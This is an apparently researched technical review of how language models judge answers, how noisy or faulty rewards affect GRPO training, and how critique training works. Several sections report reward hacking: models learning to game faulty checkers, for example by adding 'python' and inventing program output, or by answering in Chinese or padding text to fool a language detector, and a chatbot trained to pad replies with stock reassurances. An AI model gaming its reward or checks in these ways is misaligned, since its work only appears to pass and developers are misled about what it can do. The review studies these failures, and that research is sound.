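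How well a model can judge its own answers depends on what kind of mistakes it makes. Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly. Half of its wrong answers come from slips, and the other half come from a false belief, which affects only some of its answers. When it judges its own work, it accepts 80% of right answers, 20% of slips and 80% of the answers based on the belief. It therefore accepts 50% of all wrong answers, and keeping only the answers it accepts raises accuracy from 50% to 62%. A judge that accepted the same shares of right answers and slips, but only 20% of the answers based on the belief, would raise accuracy to 80%.

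This could explain why Lu and colleagues found larger gains across families, since models from the same developer probably learned from much of the same data. But models from different families can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, did so more than 99% of the time. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so as models improve, it may become harder to find a judge that makes different mistakes.

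*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and shows how much shared errors can limit a majority vote. At least one model chose the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These models were answering questions, not judging answers, but panels of model judges also share mistakes.

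If r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, a panel of k judges provides about as much evidence as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. For the panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), r was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 in total, while independent judges would all have been wrong on less than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.206 among ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5. Different model families, styles of prompt and random starting points for training did not remove the shared errors.

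The formula measures how much evidence the votes contain and doesn't predict how often the majority will be right. As the example with deceptive answers shows, a larger panel can be less accurate than a single judge.

### Combining weak judges

Combining several ways of judging answers can work better than using any one alone, even when they share some mistakes. Song and colleagues had the same model judge its answers in three ways: by the probability it gave to the label "Correct", by a verdict after written reasoning, and by a score out of ten after written reasoning. For Qwen-2 72B, these methods produced gaps of 2.4, 2.5 and 2.1 points. Keeping only the answers that passed all three checks raised the gap to 3.65 points.

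The scores from different methods were only weakly correlated, even though they came from the same model. Some of the model's mistakes must therefore have depended on how the researchers asked for the judgement. Asking in several ways can catch those mistakes, but it is much less likely to correct a mistaken belief, such as the one about the baker's dozen. Combining methods also helps little if one of them carries no information. For Qwen-2 0.5B, labelling alone produced a gap of 3.4 points, but requiring all three checks reduced it to 3.1.

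*Weaver*, the Hazy Research system whose GPQA data appeared earlier, combines many judges. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. They used 33 other judges to choose among the answers. Some were language models instructed to judge, and others were reward models, which developers train specifically to score answers.

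| How the answer was chosen | GPQA Diamond | Average of four tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| First answer | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Self-verification | 43.1% | 68.2% |
| Majority vote among the answers | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Simple average of ten reward models | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| *Weaver* | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect judge | 81.0% | 91.9% |

Self-verification did no better than taking the first answer. (Saad-Falcon and colleagues give self-verification's average as 66.9%, but their results for the four tests average 68.2%.) Averaging the scores of the ten reward models that did best on a standard test of such models added less than a point. *Weaver* added more than 19 points.

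It does this by giving more weight to better judges. First it turns every score into a verdict and removes judges that seem uninformative. It then estimates the error rates of the rest from how often they agree. If p is the share of right answers, and two judges have true-positive rates t₁ and t₂ and false-positive rates f₁ and f₂, the chance that both accept an answer is

p t₁t₂ + (1 − p) f₁f₂,

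provided that their errors are independent. The program can observe how often each pair agrees, and it estimates p from known answers to 1% of the questions. It then looks for the error rates that best fit all the pairs. When a judge accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by that judge's t/f, the same ratio that determines the gain from filtering. A rejection multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f), which lowers the odds if the judge is any good.

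The calculation assumes that the judges' errors are independent, so if ten judges share a mistaken belief, it counts that belief as ten separate pieces of evidence. It may also overestimate the judges' accuracy because they agree so often. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding judges improved accuracy by up to 8.5% over the best single judge, but that each additional judge helped less. They attribute this to shared biases on hard questions.

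*Weaver* also trained a small model, with about 400 million parameters, to imitate its combined scores. On questions it had not seen in training, the small model kept about 98% of *Weaver*'s accuracy. It had less than a hundredth as many parameters as the generator whose answers it judged, so a useful judge can be much smaller than the generator, at least on questions similar to those it was trained on.

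The size of *Weaver*'s improvement is uncertain. Iyengar got 43% on GPQA with *Weaver*'s combined score, far below the 72.1% in the table and no better than taking the first answer. This may be because Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tried grouping questions by the share of right answers and fitting a separate model to each group, though neither result establishes that this caused the difference. Such grouping requires knowing which answers are right, which a system wouldn't know in ordinary use.

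## How many wrong rewards can reinforcement learning tolerate?

Reinforcement learning can work well even when a fifth of the rewards are wrong, if the judge's mistakes are random. If the judge makes the same mistake every time, the model may learn to exploit it, so even a judge that makes few mistakes at the start can ruin the training.

### Comparing answers within a group

The experiments in this section mostly use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, or close variants of it. For each question, training goes through four steps:

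1. The model writes several answers, between 4 and 16 in these experiments.
2. The judge gives each answer a reward, such as 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. This gives the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

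In the bakery example, the model answered 408, 398, 408 and 384. A perfect judge would give rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If the judge misses the error in 398, the three accepted answers each get an advantage of +0.58 and 384 gets −1.73, so training reinforces 398 as strongly as each correct answer. If the judge accepts or rejects all four answers, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

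### Why an imperfect reward can still point the right way

Training uses thousands of groups, so random mistakes can partly cancel out. As before, let p be the generator's accuracy on a question, t the judge's true-positive rate and f its false-positive rate. A right answer earns an average reward of t and a wrong one f. The average over all answers is the share that the judge accepts, s = pt + (1 − p)f, and the standard deviation is √(s(1 − s)). In a large group, the expected advantages are therefore

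right answer: (t − s) / √(s(1 − s))

wrong answer: (f − s) / √(s(1 − s)).

Subtracting the second from the first gives

expected difference = (t − f) / √(s(1 − s)).

The numerator is Youden's index, so training favours right answers on average whenever the index is positive, which is also the condition for filtering.

The denominator affects how strongly it does so. With the judge from the table of 100 answers (t = 0.8, f = 0.2) and a generator that is right 90% of the time, the expected difference is 1.37. A perfect judge would give 3.33, so this judge provides only 41% of the signal, although its index is 0.6. If the generator were right half the time, the judge would provide 60% of the signal.

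### Learning, drift and unlearning

Rad and colleagues use this result to model how accuracy changes during training. In their simplest version, the model gives either a right or a wrong answer to a question, and

speed of improvement ∝ p²(1 − p)² × (t − f) / √(s(1 − s)).

Progress is slow when p is close to 0 or 1, because few groups then contain both right and wrong answers, and because probabilities near 0 or 1 respond less to each update.

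If Youden's index is positive, the model's accuracy rises towards 100%, and if it is negative, accuracy falls towards zero. If the index is zero, accuracy has no tendency to rise or fall, though it may drift by chance.

In Rad and colleagues' model, training with any positive index eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect judge, and noise only makes it take longer. They call this "rate, not fate". They estimate that an index of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps, but the delay can be much longer near the end of training. Doubling the training time eventually cuts the remaining error to a quarter if the judge never rejects right answers, but only to a half if it rejects some of them at random.

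The researchers tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight answers per group. The judge ran tests on each program, and they randomly changed some of its verdicts. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on its first attempt. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Youden's index | Accuracy after training |
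|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |

The results fit the three regimes well, but they don't test whether noise leaves the end point unchanged. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind, and Rad and colleagues take no position on what would happen later. The collapse at −0.1 may also have had another cause. As the model got worse, its answers may have grown longer, and the program gave no reward to answers it cut off.

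The two judges with an index of 0.3 led to different accuracies, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives tend to do more damage than false negatives. By their formula, though, which error does more damage should depend on how hard the questions are. At the model's starting accuracy, the judge that rejects 70% of right answers produces the larger difference in advantage, because it accepts few answers and so its rewards vary less. Once the model is right more than half the time, the judge that accepts 70% of wrong answers produces the larger difference.

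The model makes strong assumptions. It treats each question separately, although a real language model can apply what it learns from one question to another. It assumes the judge's errors are random, so the judge is equally likely to accept any wrong answer to a given question. It also requires the generator to produce a right answer sometimes, since training can't reinforce an answer that never appears. If the generator is right 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight answers contain no right answer. A perfect judge rejects every answer in those groups, so they provide no training signal. If the judge mistakenly accepts one of the answers, training reinforces it.

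### An experiment with up to half the rewards reversed

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. Each problem had three tests, and the reward was the share of tests the program passed. For a chosen fraction of groups, the researchers reversed every test result. They chose the groups again each time, so a problem with reversed rewards one time could have correct rewards the next.

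The untrained model scored 0.487 on 90 validation problems. The table gives the average of two evaluations near the end of training, always using the correct test results.

| Groups reversed | Runs | Score | Difference from clean training, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | | |
| 5% | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
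| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

With up to 20% noise, the measured loss stayed within one point, but the confidence intervals include larger losses and don't account for the uncertainty from using only 90 problems. At 50% noise, the four runs varied so much that the interval includes impossibly large losses.

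Reversing a whole group is a mild kind of error. If a reward r becomes 1 − r for every answer, each answer's distance from the average changes sign and the standard deviation stays the same. All the advantages are therefore reversed. If this happens with probability q,

expected advantage = (1 − q) × advantage − q × advantage = (1 − 2q) × advantage.

With rewards reversed in 20% of groups, the expected signal is 60% as strong as with correct rewards. At 40% it is 20% as strong, which could explain the marked drop, and at 50% it is zero. The calculation describes the average update before GRPO limits the size of each one, so it doesn't predict the final score.

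Errors on single answers do more harm than errors that reverse a whole group, even if Youden's index is the same. Suppose the generator is right 90% of the time. With a perfect judge, the expected difference in advantage between right and wrong answers is 3.33. Reversing every verdict in 10% of groups reduces it to 2.67, but reversing 10% of single verdicts reduces it to 2.08, because these errors also increase the standard deviation within groups. If all 16 answers in a group are right, reversing the whole group still gives every answer the same reward, so the model learns nothing from it. With single reversals, there is an 81% chance that at least one right answer gets a lower reward than the others, and training then makes that answer less likely.

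Plesner and colleagues found the expected pattern at 10% noise. Qwen3 8B's final score was 0.884 with clean training, 0.883 when whole groups were reversed, 0.863 when whole answers were reversed one at a time, and 0.852 when individual test results were reversed. GLM4 9B also did worse with errors on single answers. But most of these comparisons used only one or two runs per setting, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

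Some of the improvement may not come from better programming. Many early answers ran out of space before they contained a finished program, and the researchers never reversed the penalty for leaving out the code. The model could therefore learn to finish its answers even when the test results were useless. This may be why its best score during training averaged 0.599 at 50% noise, which was higher than before training, although the score later fell.

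In a small check on GPQA, the science questions used in earlier sections, Qwen3 8B improved from 0.540 to 0.600 with correct rewards and to 0.603 with 30% of groups reversed. These are the best scores from one run each, so they don't show that noise is harmless on science questions.

### Can noise lower the final accuracy?

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that random noise makes training settle at a lower accuracy. This appears to contradict "rate, not fate", but they analyse training with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. That penalty prevents the model from moving towards right answers indefinitely. In their analysis, the odds of a right answer settle where

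final odds = starting odds × exp((t − f) / (β√(s(1 − s)))),

with β setting the strength of the penalty, as in the first section, and s measured at the final accuracy. A lower Youden's index reduces the final odds. Rad and colleagues also find that the end point depends on the index once they add such a penalty, so the two theories agree.

The loss in the theorem can be small, depending on β. Suppose a generator starts at 50% accuracy on a question. With β = 2, the formula gives a final accuracy of 76% for a perfect judge and 65% for the judge in the table of 100 answers. With β = 0.1, final accuracy is above 99.99% for both judges. The experiments by Rad and colleagues and by Plesner and colleagues used no penalty, so they can't test this effect.

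Researchers have reported conflicting results in mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen models could improve even when the rewards were wrong or assigned at random. They attributed the gains from random rewards to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far a single update can change the model. Random rewards push an answer's probability up as often as down, so the pushes should cancel, but they may not once clipping has removed some of them. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must come from changing how the model uses abilities it already has.

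Zhu and Kang (2026) replied in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that noise does harm training. According to *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), Zhu and Kang found that performance collapsed when they replaced the correct answers in the answer key with random ones. When they used wrong answers from another language model instead, the generator still improved, but by less. However, Egashira and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Lv and colleagues that found little loss with up to 40% of rewards reversed at random.

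These experiments used different kinds of error. If a program reverses 40% of verdicts at random, Youden's index is still 0.2 on every question, and a right answer earns more than a wrong one on average. But if the answer key is wrong on a question, the judge always rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one in the key. The index on that question can't be positive, whatever its average over the dataset, and more training won't make the error cancel out.

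### Mistakes that a model can learn to exploit

Real judges often repeat the same mistakes. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) reports that small changes, such as a full stop or a new line at the end of an answer, accounted for most of the errors it found in automatic checkers. A model can learn to avoid a format that the checker wrongly rejects, or to use one that the checker wrongly accepts.

Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B with language models as judges, which predicted whether a program would pass each test. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 with the actual tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and ended at 0.652, although the judge's rewards kept rising. This looks like reward hacking, but the researchers did not identify a trick the model had learned.

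Both judges accepted more than 90% of right answers, but the smaller one had lower precision, which suggests that false positives caused the damage. However, each judge assessed a different model's answers, and precision also depends on the share of those answers that are right. There was only one training run with each judge, so the comparison can't show which kind of error mattered or how good a judge needs to be.

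Egashira and colleagues studied repeated errors in a more controlled way. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers. Both models got about 20% of answers right before training and about 90% after training with a perfect checker. The researchers then gave the checker specific faults.

| Fault in the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower, but reaches a similar accuracy |
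| Rejects right answers written in English | Much slower, but still improves |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

Rejecting right answers did less lasting damage because the models could find another way to earn the reward. When the checker rejected answers in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the program used to detect the language. Neither change prevented the models from getting better at arithmetic. (If a checker rejected every answer in some subject, however, the model would have nothing to learn from there.)

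False positives were more dangerous because the models could earn the full reward without solving the problem. When the checker's fault was to accept approximate answers, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Youden's index had fallen close to zero, so the rewards gave the models little left to learn from.

"Certainly" and "python" had different effects because of what the models wrote with them. The models mostly put "Certainly" at the start of an ordinary solution, but with "python" they wrote something resembling a program and then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measured this difference before training by using a perfect judge to calculate the average true advantage of answers containing each phrase. Common phrases tended to cause collapse if their average was negative and a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative average usually faded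 away.

Training can go worse even when the checker makes fewer errors at the start. One checker accepted approximate answers only on one side of the right number, while another accepted them on both sides. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but training with it went worse, especially for OLMo, perhaps because the model learned to make its answers consistently too high or too low.

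Rad and colleagues' model can explain how a judge with a good Youden's index can cause such failures. In their model, if several right methods earn the same reward, the one the generator uses most often at first gradually displaces the others. A wrong answer that the judge always accepts earns the same reward as a right one, so it can displace the right methods in the same way if it starts out as the most common.

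Suppose a generator gives the right answer to a question 20% of the time, a particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and other wrong answers the rest of the time. The judge accepts only the right answer and that particular wrong answer. It therefore accepts every right answer and 37.5% of wrong ones, which gives an index of 0.625, slightly better than the judge in the table of 100 answers. At first, both accepted answers become more common. In the long run, the wrong answer displaces the right one, though the change slows as rejected answers disappear. If the judge instead had a 37.5% chance of accepting any wrong answer each time it appeared, the index would be the same, but the right answer would displace the wrong ones because it would be rewarded more often than any of them.

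### What happened with faulty tests

False positives that occur in practice can be less harmful than the ones Egashira and colleagues planted. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP problems with two sets of tests. One was the original set, about three tests per problem, which accepts some wrong programs every time. The other used about 105 additional tests per problem. Zhang fixed the main analysis before running the experiment and used the additional tests to evaluate both versions of the model on new problems.

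After 400 steps and five runs of each version, the model trained on the better tests was only 0.20 percentage points ahead. The 90% confidence interval was −0.42 to +0.74 points, within the limit of 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance. This is evidence against a large loss at this scale, but training itself improved accuracy by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 points on a second set of programming problems. A loss of 0.7 points, which the interval allows, would therefore be a substantial part of the benefit.

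The original tests did reward bad code. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that were rewarded for passing the original tests but failed the additional ones. About 48% were wrong, and most of the others failed because of problems such as faults in the additional tests. The share of rewards going to programs that failed the additional tests did not grow during training. Further runs of 800 steps with two other small models also showed no growth, although a moderate increase could easily have gone undetected for one of the models.

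The models already produced many of the same wrong programs before training, so Zhang suggests that the tests reinforced errors the models already made and did not teach them new tricks. That would also fit the small effect on new problems. A word such as "Certainly" earned a reward on every arithmetic question, while a wrong program that passes three weak tests usually earns a reward on only one problem. These experiments don't rule out that a larger model or a longer training run could find a trick that works on many problems.

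### Correcting the rewards

If a judge's errors are random and their rates are known, a developer can correct the rewards on average by replacing each reward r with

corrected reward = (r − f) / (t − f).

For the judge in the table of 100 answers, an accepted answer then earns 1.33 and a rejected one −0.33. On average, right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, as they would with a perfect judge.

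But this correction doesn't make the verdicts correct, and in ordinary GRPO it may change nothing. If the error rates are the same for every answer in a group, the correction shifts and rescales all the rewards equally, and GRPO's advantage calculation removes both effects. Developers therefore have to apply a correction elsewhere or change how they calculate the advantages.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed two corrections for wrong rewards. One of them needs only the false-negative rate, according to *Where the Verifier Fails*. Noise did more harm in Cai, Wang and colleagues' experiments than in some others, but the correction recovered the lost performance. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes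 at each step. That makes sense for random errors, since they mostly weaken the training signal. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models and used them to correct training, which raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 points in programming.

These methods can't identify a particular wrong answer that the judge always accepts. Their estimates can also become outdated when the generator learns to produce more of the answers the judge gets wrong.

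Occasionally using a better judge may help with repeated errors. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker once every ten steps mostly prevented the early plateaus. In the "python" case, it only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the perfect checker every second step. The models often kept the habit that fooled the faulty checker but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

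Developers can also look for faulty tests before training. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each problem and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. These counts predicted fairly well which problems would later produce rewards for such programs (a rank correlation of 0.80). Half of these rewards came from 18 of the 250 problems, so fixing a small number of tests could remove many of them.

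## Does learning to critique make a model better at solving?

A critique contains more information than a reward, so it could be better to train on. Writing a critique also takes some of the same skills as solving the problem, so practice at one might help with the other.

In most experiments, learning to critique has made models better at solving problems, but nearly all of these experiments use help from outside the model. A stronger model may write the critiques, or known answers may determine which critiques are rewarded. The results therefore show that critiques are useful for learning, not that a model's own judgement is good enough for it to improve alone. Attempts at self-correction without outside help have had mixed results.

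### Critiques based on written principles

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wanted to train a chatbot to avoid harmful replies without paying people to label replies as harmful. They started with a model trained with human feedback to be helpful, but not trained to be harmless. They gave it requests designed to provoke harmful replies, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi.

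1. The model replies, often harmfully.
2. The program asks the model to criticise its reply, using one of 16 written principles picked at random. In the wifi example, the critique was that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. The program asks the model to rewrite the reply without the harmful content.
4. The program repeats the second and third steps until there are four revisions.

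Bai and colleagues then trained a new model on the revised replies, mixed with helpful replies to ordinary requests. They used the critiques only to produce the revised replies and left them out of the training data.

The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. Further revisions kept raising the replies' harmlessness scores, which came from a model trained on human judgements, but lowered their helpfulness scores. Bai and colleagues read samples from their largest model and found that the critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original replies.

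They also tried asking for a revision without a critique. Critiques helped small models but made almost no difference for large ones, perhaps because the request for a revision already specified what to remove. A model can make its advice on wifi hacking less harmful without finding a particular mistake in it, but it can't correct the bakery answer of 398 without getting the multiplication right. Inaccurate critiques are therefore likely to matter less for harmlessness than for mathematics.

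In a second stage, a model chose the less harmful of two replies, and its choices provided the reward for reinforcement learning. This reduced harm further, but too much training led to reward hacking. Some of the chatbot's replies became overly harsh, and others included stock reassurances, such as that the user was "valid, valued, and cared for".

### Imitating a teacher's critiques

In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained models to write critiques. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on selected examples, and normally the model learns to reproduce a solution to a question. In critique fine-tuning, it sees a question with a proposed answer and learns to reproduce a critique of that answer. In testing, the model solves problems directly and writes no critique, so any gain must come from the training's effect on its problem-solving.

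The training set contained 50,000 questions and answers, mostly from educational websites. GPT-4o wrote the critiques and judged about 56% of the answers correct. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on the original answers, on answers that GPT-4o judged correct, and on answers that GPT-4o wrote. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Training data | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
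|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 20.3% | 37.4% | 37.8% |
| Original answers | 16.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Answers approved by GPT-4o | 21.8% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
| Answers written by GPT-4o | 24.0% | 36.8% | 50.4% |
| Critiques written by GPT-4o | 27.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |

Training on critiques beat the best ordinary fine-tuning by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points. The last two rows are the most informative comparison because GPT-4o was the teacher in both. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still reached 55.2% when the researchers used only critiques about as long as ordinary solutions, so the fact that critiques are usually longer doesn't explain the difference.

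Many of the critiques were faulty. Wang, Yue and Chen checked 50 by hand and found problems in roughly 20%, such as a missed error, a criticism of a correct step or an imprecise explanation. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. In one example, a solution gave the wrong roots for a quadratic equation, and GPT-4o approved it after inventing a step that made the numbers fit. The correction that the researchers print next to this critique is also wrong, which shows how hard critiques can be to check. (The equation is 43x²/5 + 5x + 28/5 = 0, and its roots are (−25 ± i√4191)/86.)

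Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 52.0% when trained on critiques from GPT-4o-mini, compared with 57.1% when trained on critiques from the stronger GPT-4o. The weaker teacher's critiques still worked slightly better than GPT-4o's solutions, which gave 50.4%. Critiques therefore don't have to be perfect to be useful for training. Random errors in them may partly cancel out over thousands of examples, as they do in rewards. But the two teachers' critiques may have differed in detail as well as accuracy, so the experiment can't show how many errors the training could tolerate.

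Qwen2.5-Math-7B became much better at solving problems after training on 50,000 critiques, but it did not become a useful judge of its own answers. The researchers had the trained model solve a problem, judge its solution in a separate step and try again if it rejected the solution, up to eight times. This filtering should help if the model is more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones. On the MATH test, accuracy was 77.9% with this procedure and 78.8% without it. When the researchers increased the randomness of the answers, which gives a filter more to choose from, accuracy was 74.6% with it and 75.2% without. The model sometimes missed its own errors and sometimes rejected correct solutions.

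Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, reduced the training material to a single problem, which was to find the wind speed that exerts a certain pressure on a sail. Ten open models each wrote ten solutions, and seven commercial models critiqued every solution. The researchers removed incorrect or inconsistent critiques and trained on 600 of the rest. The results below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, again averaged over six mathematics tests.

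| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---:|
| None | 27.3% |
| 600 correct solutions to the one problem | 22.9% |
| Solutions to about 40,900 problems | 28.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on the one problem | 40.2% |
| 600 critiques of solutions to the one problem | 42.2% |

The critique training took about five GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning took more than 120 to reach a similar level. The gain of almost 15 points may be overstated, because another group's more careful evaluation scored the untrained model higher, at 32.2%. Llama-3.2-3B, from a different model family, gained only 4.2 points.

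Filtering didn't remove every bad critique. In the example that Wang, Nie and colleagues print, the critique approves an answer of 12 miles per hour. The cube of the speed should be 2,048, which makes the right speed about 12.7, but the cube of 12 is 1,728. The critique includes a check of the answer, but it miscalculates 1,728 × 4 / 256 as 32 instead of 27.

Critiques of one problem can't teach a model much mathematics, so the training probably brought out abilities the model already had, as the researchers conclude. *Spurious Rewards* offered a similar explanation for Qwen models that improved with random rewards. The one-problem method also gave mixed results on models that were already good at reasoning. It may therefore be a way to improve a base model with little compute, but these results give no reason to expect further gains from repeating it.

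### Rewarding critiques with known answers

When the correct answers are known, developers don't need a teacher to write critiques, because the model can write its own and be rewarded when its verdict is correct. *Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to programming. On 20% of the training questions, the model critiqued a program written by another model and ended with a verdict of true or false. Its reward was 1 if the verdict matched the result of running tests on the program, and 0 otherwise. On the other 80%, the model wrote a program itself, and its reward was the share of tests the program passed.

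Even the labels for the verdicts were imperfect. Some tests ran so slowly that correct programs could fail them, so the researchers counted a program as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests. As a result, some faulty programs also counted as correct.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on different shares of critique data, keeping the total amount of data the same. The table gives the average of five programming scores.

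| Training | Average score |
|---|---:|
| None | 44.8 |
| Writing programs only | 45.7 |
| 20% critiques | 47.2 |
| 50% critiques | 46.2 |
| Critiques only | 44.5 |

A moderate amount of critique practice improved the model's programming, but training on critiques alone did not. Ruan and colleagues suggest that a model trained only to judge gets used to judging and becomes less suited to writing complete programs. The differences are small. Training with 20% critiques beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 1.5 points across five tests, or by 1.2 points without the test that the researchers also used to choose which version of each model to keep. The advantage was larger, at 4.0 points, on four logic tasks unrelated to the programming questions in the training data.

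The trained model was again unable to pick out its own best answers. It wrote ten programs for each problem and critiqued each one 64 times, but choosing the program with the most favourable verdicts did not improve accuracy. The researchers point out that the model saw only the finished programs, without the reasoning behind them, and suggest that critique training instead helps the model to reason more thoroughly while it is working on an answer.

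*Critique-Coder* rewards only the verdict, so a critique that rejects a wrong program for an invented reason gets the same reward as one that finds the bug. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, wanted critiques that also help a solver correct its answers. They trained a separate critic and left the solver unchanged, so their results show whether better critiques help during revision, not whether learning to critique makes a model better at solving problems on its own.

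The researchers first rewarded the critic when the solver's revised answer was right. The critic became too cautious, and the solver spoiled fewer right answers but didn't repair many more wrong ones. Rewarding the improvement from the first answer to the second had the same result. This is unsurprising, since the critic has no influence on the first answer and can increase either reward only by making the second answer right.

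They then tried a reward of 1 for a repaired answer, 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right, and 0 if the final answer was wrong. This made the critic too aggressive. Suppose that 80% of first answers are right and the critic can't tell which. If it always advises the solver to keep its answer, its average reward is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Now suppose it always advises a change, and the solver repairs 30% of wrong answers but spoils 20% of right ones. The average reward is then

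0.2 × 0.3 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.188.

The critic earns more, but the solver's accuracy falls from 80% to 70%.

Xi and colleagues found that none of these rewards taught the critic to recognise both right and wrong answers. As it got better at recognising one, it got worse at recognising the other. They therefore divided the training into two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. In the second,

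reward = (1 if the revised answer is right) + β₁ × (1 if the verdict is right),

where β₁ sets the importance of the verdict. A penalty also discourages the critic from drifting away from what it learned in the first stage. For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers report a gain of 9.02% on the kinds of task used in training and 5.70% on other tasks.

This reward still doesn't check directly whether the critic's reasons are true. DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 system for mathematical reasoning, addresses this by grading the critiques themselves. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) reports that the grades come from a "meta-verifier" trained on human assessments of feedback, and that the critic receives them as an additional reward. Wu and Raghunathan tried the idea on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, but it had little effect.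 They had no access to the original meta-verifier and used GPT-5.2 instead, so their result is weak evidence of how well DeepSeekMath-V2 works.

### Learning to find errors without the solution

Another way to get better critiques is to show the critic a correct solution. If the model that took a baker's dozen for 12 also sees a solution that multiplies 17 by 13, it only has to compare the two to find its mistake. *Critique to Verify* (2025) does this so that a small model can write critiques for training. Otherwise, writing them often requires a powerful commercial model.

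Wu and Raghunathan use the same advantage to teach a model to critique without the solution. They call their method self-trained verification.

1. A generator writes a solution to a training problem.
2. The judge reads the problem and the solution, then writes a verdict and a critique.
3. The same model, acting as a teacher, also sees a reference solution. For each word or part of a word in the judge's critique, it calculates how likely it would have been to write each possible continuation.
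4. Training moves the judge's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The judge also earns a reward for a correct verdict. No person or stronger model has to write or grade critiques, but training uses reference solutions, which contain a great deal of outside information. After training, the judge works without them.

It matters that the judge learns from critiques it writes itself. When Wu and Raghunathan simply fine-tuned it on the teacher's critiques, there was no improvement. They suggest that the judge learned only how to continue the teacher's text, and not how to continue its own once that differed from anything in its training data. Kumar and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a model on a fixed collection of old errors.

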